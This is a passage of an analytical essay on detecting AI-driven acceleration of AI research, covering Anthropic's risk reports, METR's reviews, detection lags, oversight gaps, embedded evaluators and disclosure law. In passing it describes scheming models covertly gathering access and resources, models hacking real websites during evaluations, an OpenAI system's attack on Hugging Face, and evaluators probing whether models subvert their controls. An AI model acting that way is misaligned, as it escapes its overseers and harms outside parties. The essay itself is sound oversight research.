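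That is reasonable evidence, but it comes too late for the developer, because it accumulates while the company's researchers are already using the model. If the public had found that Opus 4.6 could automate research, Anthropic would have learned this months late. If a model never leaves the company, nobody outside can produce such evidence. Anthropic had such a model, Model 2, by the summer. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release it externally.

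The review also took time. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and shared the two finished versions on 27 April, 52 days after starting. The review confirmed the verdict on Opus 4.6, but by then Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's strongest model. METR had to specify that its conclusions did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which was a large step up in capability.

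### August: a lower confidence and a new test

Anthropic published its next assessment on 14 August, describing the situation as of 15 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since February, so the two verdicts use different thresholds and are not directly comparable.

Anthropic rated the risk low, up from very low in February. Webull (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was also less confident than before, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Saturation was already a problem for most of the tests in February, when Anthropic hoped to develop new methods, and five months of further progress had made it worse.

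Anthropic had a new test, CoBench, in which the model has to find the root causes of problems that the company's own staff had once solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, which is a sensible way to keep a new test from being saturated from the start. Mowshowitz gives the scores as 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Anthropic's threshold for a model that could fully substitute for its research staff is 85%.

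On these numbers Model 2 was 22 points short, which supports Anthropic's verdict on substitution. But it is hard to tell from the scores how far short that is. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 broadly similar even though they differ by 4.5 points, so differences of a few points may not mean much. On another of Anthropic's measures, a combined index of many benchmarks, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress and suspects is too low. Its lead on CoBench looks considerably larger. Readers have to decide which measure to trust for a model that the company built for its own use. Diagnosing problems that somebody has already noticed is also a different skill from deciding what to work on.

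In February, Anthropic reported that nobody inside the company thought models could replace junior employees within several months. According to Mowshowitz, substantial numbers of its engineers were later starting to say that they could.

None of this settled whether the pace had doubled. *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026) points out that Anthropic's data showed capabilities growing faster than a straight line, but not by as much as the doubling in its policy. Anthropic also believed AI had not caused the jump to Mythos, which weakened the case for attributing any doubling to AI.

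Anthropic also rated the risk low because it regards a doubling of the pace of progress as a potential early warning. The danger it considers most relevant to its decisions is a year in which effective scale grows by roughly a thousand to ten billion times. On the illustrative baseline in Anthropic's policy, a normal year multiplies effective scale by nine, so three normal years of progress in one would multiply it by 729. A thousandfold year is therefore only slightly more than three times the normal pace, while the upper end of the range is more than ten times the normal pace. The early warning may come well ahead of the danger or only a little ahead of it, depending on which part of the range matters.

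### November: plausibly over the line

For its second review, METR had a private version of the August report and a large amount of other internal data. It accepted the low risk rating but thought the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

Both verdicts are compatible with METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, because the threshold of two lies well inside it. The disagreement is about how sure a developer should be before it declares the threshold crossed. July's models may well have been below the threshold if a crossing has to be more likely than not, but they count as having crossed it if a plausible crossing is enough. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain.

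METR also had hindsight. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. A trend becomes clearer as more models extend it, so an evaluator in November could see the slope around July better than anyone could have in July. Even a perfectly candid company with excellent staff would have had some lag in recognising the speed-up.

### What 113 days can measure

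METR published its review 113 days after the date that Anthropic's August report described. In that time, the length of task that models can complete grows by about 44% if it doubles every 7 months, as the older estimate has it, and doubles if it grows tenfold a year. If 113 days were the true detection lag, the models in use at the end of it could handle tasks up to twice as long as the disputed models could.

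But the figure is a poor measure of the lag. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the dates of METR's work at the company, which show what took most of the time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after 15 July |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | The date that Anthropic's August report describes | 0 |
| 12 August | METR staff start work at Anthropic | 28 |
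| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report | 30 |
| 29 October | METR staff finish | 106 |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review | 113 |
| 10 November | Anthropic states in a securities filing that it has met the threshold | 118 |

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent 78 of those days on work that covered much more than whether July's models had crossed a threshold. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. They may have formed their view of the July models weeks before they finished, and they then had to write it up and give Anthropic the chance to redact it. Outsiders could read the conclusion only when it was published, but Anthropic's managers, who were best placed to act, had the data throughout and had already lowered their confidence by 14 August.

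The starting date is misleading in the opposite direction, because 15 July was only the report's cut-off. The models it covered already existed by then, and if any of them crossed the threshold, it did so earlier by an unknown amount. The true lag could therefore be shorter or longer than 113 days.

The lag could also be zero, since most researchers closest to the question doubted that the July models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's statement of 10 November does not prove that the August verdict was wrong, because it was partly a forecast and the pace had four more months to rise. Proving a miss would require agreement that the models had crossed the threshold by July, and nobody has established that.

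The record is more informative about the time between verdict and acceptance, which was short. In the first days of November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra argued that METR's assessment and the policy's wording together implied that Anthropic had already crossed it. Four days later, the company said that it had. Anthropic may have been reaching that conclusion anyway, and securities law gives a company about to sell shares a strong reason to be frank about its risks. Still, there is no sign that Anthropic resisted an unwelcome verdict for months. Most of the delay came earlier, while everyone was still working out what the evidence meant.

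### A lag with known dates

Another case from the August report allows a cleaner measurement of detection lag, though for a different kind of oversight. Anthropic uses classifiers, automatic filters that screen conversations with its models, to block help with biological weapons. It discovered that these filters had not been running on conversations with contractors. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, puts the gap at eleven months, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of unfiltered conversations at 133 million.

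Anthropic then had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, review every message people sent in the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful material out of the models. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk to the outside world.

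A formal risk assessment had nevertheless missed the gap. Anthropic's February report had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and in August the company retroactively changed that rating to low. It also concluded that other undiscovered problems of the same sort were now more likely.

Mowshowitz cites 141,006 occasions when models had unintended internet access during an evaluation, including three incidents where they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

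A research capability could go unrecognised for less or more than eleven months. It should come to light sooner in one respect, because hundreds of researchers work with a new model every day and have good reason to notice if it starts doing their jobs, whereas a contractor with an ordinary question can't tell that a filter is off. But it could also take longer, because a capability is harder to check for. A filter is either on or off, and anyone who had thought to check could have had a definite answer within hours. Anthropic's staff and METR spent months asking whether AI had doubled the pace of research, and they still disagreed about July.

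Discovery was also more useful in the case of the filters, because the conversations were still on record. Anthropic could switch the protection on and search the whole period for what it had missed. A company that discovers a research capability eleven months late can search its logs too, but by then it has trained other models with the help of the one it misjudged.

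## Could outsiders see the acceleration?

If a developer misjudges its own model, outsiders might still notice the effects, which would shorten the detection lag. Outsiders also matter when the developer judges its model correctly, because only governments can bind every developer at once. For a response that binds them all, the lag lasts until a government finds out.

### Reasons to expect a blind spot

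In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that the most advanced AI systems will appear first inside the companies that build them, and that some may never leave. They reason that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do their job may be worth more doing it than being sold as a product. The first company with such a model can use it to extend its lead, and selling access to rivals would shrink that lead, so the company has a reason to release less just as its research speeds up.

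They describe two ways this could go badly. A company might unknowingly put a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, to work on AI research, where it could gather access and resources undetected. Alternatively, an "intelligence explosion" inside one company could disrupt democratic institutions by giving that company enormous power that nobody outside could see or check. The first case involves a miss by the company, but in the second the company may know exactly what it has while outsiders do not.

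This argument is based on incentives. Stix and colleagues acknowledge a significant gap in public information about how companies use their models internally, so the secrecy they worry about also makes their prediction hard to check.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether they expected companies to keep such models to themselves. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. The interviewers found them through publications, conference workshops, recommendations and professional contacts.

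The paper's abstract reports that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The body of the paper gives a weaker result. Of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Even if all six expected internal use, the total would be 16, one fewer than the abstract reports. The sample was small and not random, and Claude, an AI model, sorted the answers into categories. The study shows that the expectation was common among researchers willing to discuss the subject in 2025, but not how common it was across the field.

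Twelve participants mentioned the advantage over competitors as a reason to keep a model private, and ten mentioned limited compute, since a chip that serves customers cannot run experiments at the same time. One former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. Ten participants mentioned financial pressure to release models. A startup founder thought people overrate the chance of secrecy, because companies that need to raise another $20 billion every year have to show investors growing revenue. A company could also keep its strongest model private and sell cheaper models trained from it. The public would then see new products regularly, but not the model used to train them.

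The gap between internal use and release dates back at least to GPT-4, which OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before releasing in 2023. By 2026, models could do much more for their developers during that gap. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as examples of models that companies used internally before releasing them. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 is a clearer case. The August risk report's account of it was already a month old when published. Mowshowitz thinks that delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

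Tests by outside evaluators did little to close this gap. According to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, evaluators until recently often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo points out that testing at that stage could not have prevented an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Outsiders learned what an unreleased system could do from the damage it caused in that attack.

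### What shows from outside

Others think an acceleration would be visible. One company researcher in the interview study objected that people talk about self-improving AI as if somebody will one day try it and get it working, whereas "to me, it seems much more gradual". If the change is gradual, outsiders could watch for several signs of it, which would appear after different delays.

| Signal | What a speed-up would look like | How late, roughly |
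|---|---|---|
| Model releases | Larger gains or shorter gaps between models | As long as the company uses a model before releasing it |
| Benchmark trends | A steeper line across several models | The release delay, plus the time to build those models |
| Compute purchases | Capacity for far more experiments | Early, but with no sign of what the chips are doing |
| Hiring | Output growing faster than the research staff | Months, because staffing follows changes in the work |
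| Securities filings | A statement from the company about its own progress | Up to a quarter, if the company has to file at all |
| Published company metrics | AI doing a growing share of the research | Weeks or months, as the company chooses |

Releases and benchmarks are the easiest signals to check, because anyone can test a public model. But an acceleration appears first in the newest models, which outsiders don't have. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, but the internal models ruled that out.

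Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and releases each one four months later, and its rate of progress doubles today. An analyst who wants to see three models on the new trend before believing in it could identify the change after 12 months with the company's data, or after 16 with public data. If the company stops releasing its best models, the analyst may never see the change. The lack of releases would be a clue, though, and two of the people Field and colleagues interviewed named a decision to keep models internal as a milestone to watch for.

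Purchases of chips and data centres are visible early enough to be useful, since a company has to order them well before it can use them. They show how much research a company could do, so they would help to rule out an explosion if the capacity were plainly too small, but they are less good at revealing one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. Someone who tracked only the company's chips would therefore have missed it. The split of compute between research and customers would reveal more, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute among the information the company considers commercially sensitive.

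Hiring is an ambiguous sign of acceleration. A company whose models do the work of junior researchers might stop recruiting them, or it might recruit more because each researcher now produces so much. A hiring freeze could also just mean that the company is short of money.

Securities filings, such as Anthropic's of 10 November, carry more weight because a company that misleads investors faces legal penalties. But a private company with no plans to sell shares to the public may never have to file one, and what a filing must include depends on what matters to investors.

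Company metrics are more detailed. Bodkin and colleagues list what the two leading developers publish. Anthropic reports on contributors' productivity, AI's role in development, the resources it uses, and its ability to oversee and intervene in what AI agents do. OpenAI reports similar figures, along with the speed of experiments and how often people have to step in on tasks of different lengths. These numbers are hard to interpret. When Anthropic published the amount of code its engineers merge per day, it warned that the rise almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity.

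A company's public summary can also sound more certain than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public August report, which put the speed-up below a factor of two, with the private version that METR read. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". An outsider deciding whether to act on a 5% or a 20% chance of a miss would have wanted to know that.

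The remaining signal is what insiders say publicly. Mowshowitz was unimpressed that METR's November findings surprised people, because those with inside information had been saying loudly for some time that timelines were short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said publicly that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, so the company did not hide the general fact. But sceptics in the interview study pointed out that AI companies answer to investors and have an incentive to exaggerate what their models can do. A company may announce an acceleration whether or not it has one, so outsiders need some way to tell whether the claim is true.

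### Measuring the oversight gap

Some of these problems would shrink if companies recorded the right data. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for how far automation has gone, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people can still oversee the work. The metrics include how researchers spend their time, the share of research spending that goes to capital, how often AI systems try to subvert the research process, and what AI systems are allowed to do.

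Few of these metrics are available to outsiders. The paper suggests that independent researchers could start by estimating headcount and the distribution of compute from public sources. It recommends confidential reporting to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Promising metrics to report are the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of compute and capital's share of spending. The other metrics depend on companies collecting the data themselves. No single metric tracks automation perfectly, so the paper suggests reading several together. For example, more use of AI in high-stakes decisions combined with more defects in AI-generated work could raise significant concerns.

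Their central idea is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the AI research process needs and how much it gets. Someone has oversight to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it. A company's capacity for oversight (its expertise, staff time and monitoring tools) only sets an upper limit, because the company can still skip checks to save money or time.

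Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's models produce 1,000 pieces of work a week that need a careful check, and staff check 700, leaving a gap of 300. The models then double their output, and better tools let the same staff check 1,400 pieces. The company still checks 70% of the work, but the gap has grown to 600. If faster progress also raises the stakes of each decision, the work needs more careful checks and the gap grows further.

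Automation can narrow the gap too. It frees researchers from routine work, and a company can monitor AI agents continuously, which staff would never accept for themselves. Whether automation narrows the gap more than it widens it is an empirical question, and some signs are discouraging. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Their own analysis of leading open-source AI projects found that code output had grown while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. Comments are a crude measure of attention, and public projects may not reflect work inside companies. Still, the findings weaken the hope that people close to the work will automatically notice what is happening. They may well see that a model is doing a great deal but be unable to tell how good it is.

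Bodkin and colleagues observe that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed values at which its published metrics would trigger limits. Anthropic does have a threshold for a doubling in the overall pace of progress, but neither company has committed to act when productivity, AI's share of the work or the rate of human intervention reaches a particular level. So if one of these three measures doubled, outsiders could not point to a commitment that requires the company to respond.

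The same paper calls Chan's metrics lagging, including the tests of models' research abilities, which Chan and colleagues class as leading indicators. Both can be right, since a test can be run after a model has acquired the ability but before a company has automated its research.

Nobody has picked the numbers because, as a forecaster in the interview study argued, the more concrete a limit becomes, the less it has to do with the danger people are worried about. For example, a limit on the share of code that AI writes would be easy to check, but a company could cross it years before anything dangerous happened, or stay under it while models chose all the experiments.

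Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people instead. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a substantial piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models. The people responsible for it have to explain it without AI help, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. Together they must thoroughly understand the design, how the implementation behaves and the process, but they need not explain why the model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably. If they fail, they must stop work on that piece and hold back any release that depends on it until they fix the problem. Repeated failures suspend the unit's authority to release anything.

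Unlike the metrics, this gives an outsider a definite result with a definite consequence. But it detects a loss of understanding, so a company whose staff understood everything could pass every audit while its research went three times as fast. The audits would catch the scheming scenario more readily than the concentration of power, because the people inside a company that is gaining power may understand their work perfectly.

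### What assessors can see, and what they can pass on

Companies have begun to give a few outsiders access to their internal work. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving METR staff employee-like access. Six people have it, and the company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to see the sensitive material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with everyone else.

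METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, published in November, is the best test so far of how that works. The evaluators saw internal benchmark scores, compute broken down by type of training, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, but no outsider could have assembled what they did see from the signals in the table above.

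Much less of the evidence reached the public. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers got METR's full conclusions about risk but had to take much of the support for them on trust.

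Anthropic's reason was that the missing information could accelerate other AI developers. That is fair from a safety point of view, since a full account of how one company doubled its pace might help others do the same. It applies less obviously to confidential disclosure. On 27 November the chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business and science wrote to Anthropic about the report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the unredacted report and the omitted material were too sensitive to give to the committee. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. For now, a legislature that wants to know how fast Anthropic's research is moving has to rely on Anthropic and METR.

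OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks differ:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out.
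- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and expects to test its monitoring as well.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

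None of them has the job of measuring how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research. They could cover all four subjects well without examining the acceleration, although they might come across evidence of it.

Outsiders might also have trouble reporting evidence of acceleration. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

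In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. This seems especially true of acceleration, because researchers are likely to notice it in their own work before it appears in any formal metric. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

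More access would still leave a problem that Cotra (2026) raised in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that the science does not yet support talk of verifying and auditing, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Evaluators of AI risk have no equivalent of the accounting rules that a bank examiner uses to check a balance sheet.

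### What the law makes companies disclose

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their most advanced models. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. They must also publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers.

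New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law starts at the same time.

The incident deadlines are short, but they start only when something goes wrong, so a company that doubles the pace of its research without a mishap has no incident to report. California's regular summaries could cover the speed-up if the company's own assessment treats it as a catastrophic risk. But if the company has missed the capability, its summary to the state will contain the same mistake, and an official with no other source of information can't correct it.

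European law is less settled. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, but lawyers still debate how far the AI Act covers models that a company only uses itself. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 EU and US legal texts and concluded that, in most of them, "deploy" could be read to include internal use. That reading would help outsiders learn about an unreleased model only if a regulator adopted it.

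Independent audits could catch an error that a company repeats in its own reports. Illinois is the first US state to require them annually for large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The requirement begins in 2028, the year OpenAI hopes to have its automated AI researcher.

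## Has AI sped up AI research gradually so far?

Some sceptics reply that AI speeds up research in small steps, so a developer that misjudges a model still has time to notice. Enough measurements now exist to test this, though most of the detailed ones describe Anthropic and may not hold for other companies. They mostly show a smooth rise, with one possible jump in spring 2026, but the rise has been so fast that the findings of one half-yearly review can be completely out of date by the next.

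### Counting code and asking staff

The longest record is of how many lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged into the company's shared code per day. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, this number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, once Claude could run code as well as suggest it. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, puts it at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times in the second. In an October securities filing, Anthropic put the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*.

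If Anthropic counted the same way throughout, code output more than doubled in one quarter, rose by 38% in the next, and then grew more than fivefold. But lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity.

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people across its research teams about how much they produced with Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was four times as much. In the survey for the February risk report, which covered only 16 people and an older model, the median was twice as much.

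Anthropic expected the true productivity gain to be somewhat less than fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is much more skeptical. It takes the claim to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy without any AI tools if every technical employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings. It considers a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely. Staff may well have meant something weaker, such as finishing the coding part of a project in a quarter of the time.

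METR's 2025 trial gives good reason to distrust such answers. METR randomly assigned experienced open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. Kwa recounts that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is out of date. The misjudgement is still relevant, because a company that relies on its staff's impressions could also overestimate or underestimate AI's effect.

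In February, METR (2026) published follow-up data on how much AI speeds up developers. The data suggested a real speed-up, but its size was hard to estimate because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. If they withheld the tasks on which AI helps most, the randomised trial would understate the effect. Such trials are also becoming harder to run because fewer people are willing to work without AI.

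### Testing the research itself

Some of Anthropic's tests are closer to research than a count of code is. In one, the company gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. These multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't carry over to the training of real models, but the comparison between models is fair.

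In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

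Choosing a research direction is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions from January to March 2026 where a researcher took an unproductive detour. It showed various models the work up to each point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

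With 129 cases, each of those figures has a margin of error of about eight points. The choice of moments also favours the models, since the researcher had gone wrong in every one. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. The models were therefore much better at avoiding a bad direction than at improving on a good one. The modest rise from 51% to 64% still suggests that their judgement is improving, and it is much closer to what a gradualist would expect than the change in code output is.

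Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

Anthropic's own models did the rating, and a model may be too generous in rating work that a similar model did. Nobody outside Anthropic has yet published a check against human ratings. The line between helping with a task and leading it is also a matter of judgement. If many tasks were just below that line in February, a fairly small improvement in ability could have moved them all over it. The figure would then have changed more than ability did, although the change in who was doing the work would still be real.

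### What eight times the code is worth

Kwa tried to estimate how much the extra code speeds up research as a whole, without relying on researchers' own sense of how much faster they are. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and that AI helps only with the coding. In the simplest economic model, research output is the square root of code output multiplied by the square root of other output. If code output rises eightfold and other output stays the same, the uplift, meaning the factor by which research output rises, is √8, or about 2.8.

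One might object that code is of little use without more thinking to go with it. Surprisingly, this barely changes the answer. If code is a poor substitute for thinking, sensible researchers will move time out of coding, so AI must have sped up each hour of coding enormously for code output to rise eightfold. If code is a good substitute, they will move time into coding, and a smaller speed-up per hour is enough. Economists measure this with an elasticity of substitution, which is higher when one input can more easily replace the other. Kwa's model gives these results for an eightfold rise:

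| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code replaces other work poorly) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 (the simple model) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 (code replaces other work easily) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

The eightfold rise even rules out the extreme case in which code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions. In that case, researchers would have no reason to more than double their code, because freeing all of their coding time would at most double their other work.

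The weak assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers produced between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's rough central value of 1.83 reduces an eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the simple model's uplift to 2.1. In a comment that Kwa prints, Nate Rush suggests that AI might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of the code might have very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code and an uplift of only 1.6.

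Kwa's best guess in July was an uplift of around 2.5 from coding tools alone, though others at METR disagreed. An uplift of 2.5 would still not double the pace of AI progress, because progress also depends on compute. Kwa cites a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the overall speed-up equals the labour speed-up raised to the power of 0.55. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.8 would make research about 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of about 3.5 would double its pace.

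By the same arithmetic, the third quarter's 45-fold increase in code would mean an uplift of 6.7 and an overall pace 2.8 times the old one. Those figures are hard to believe without a large discount for padding. But even if two thirds of the new code is worthless, the uplift is still 3.9 and the overall pace has doubled.

### METR's estimate of the overall pace

METR's October assessment measured the pace of progress more directly. Its staff worked from records and interviews, and as Brinsa notes, they neither asked for nor were given the chance to try Anthropic's unreleased models. They learned when each model became available to most employees, so they could put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though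 companies give it access and free use of their models.

The public part of the estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

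Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give results from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. To explain this gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. METR's overall judgement, a doubling with a range of 1.3 to 3, also draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

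METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so the acceleration factor is 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. With the same 80% share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the pace gives an acceleration factor of about 1.2 to 2.1.

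There are other reasons to be cautious about the estimate. The figures cover well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how well they apply to messier work. Many of the benchmarks are nearly saturated. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. None of this suggests that the estimate is biased in a particular direction, but a single assessment by a small team at one company is limited evidence.

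METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers told METR they saw "signs of life". A doubled pace therefore seems possible while people still make most of the important decisions. METR had warned about this situation in May, when it objected to using full automation as the test.

Redwood Research estimates that researchers must become about five times faster for the pace of progress to double, compared with 3.5 times in the formula Kwa uses. Cotra thinks it may now take about ten. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so each new improvement takes more work, and the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold uplift from internal models. Such reports deserve the same distrust as the earlier surveys,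 but the reported uplift has risen from two to four to twelve times within a year, and misjudgement is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

### Trends that anyone can check

METR's best-known public measure is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR set the lengths by timing hired programmers on the tasks. Understanding AI gives the example of speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, which takes a person about eight hours. By this measure, GPT-2 could do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5 could do tasks that take about three hours.

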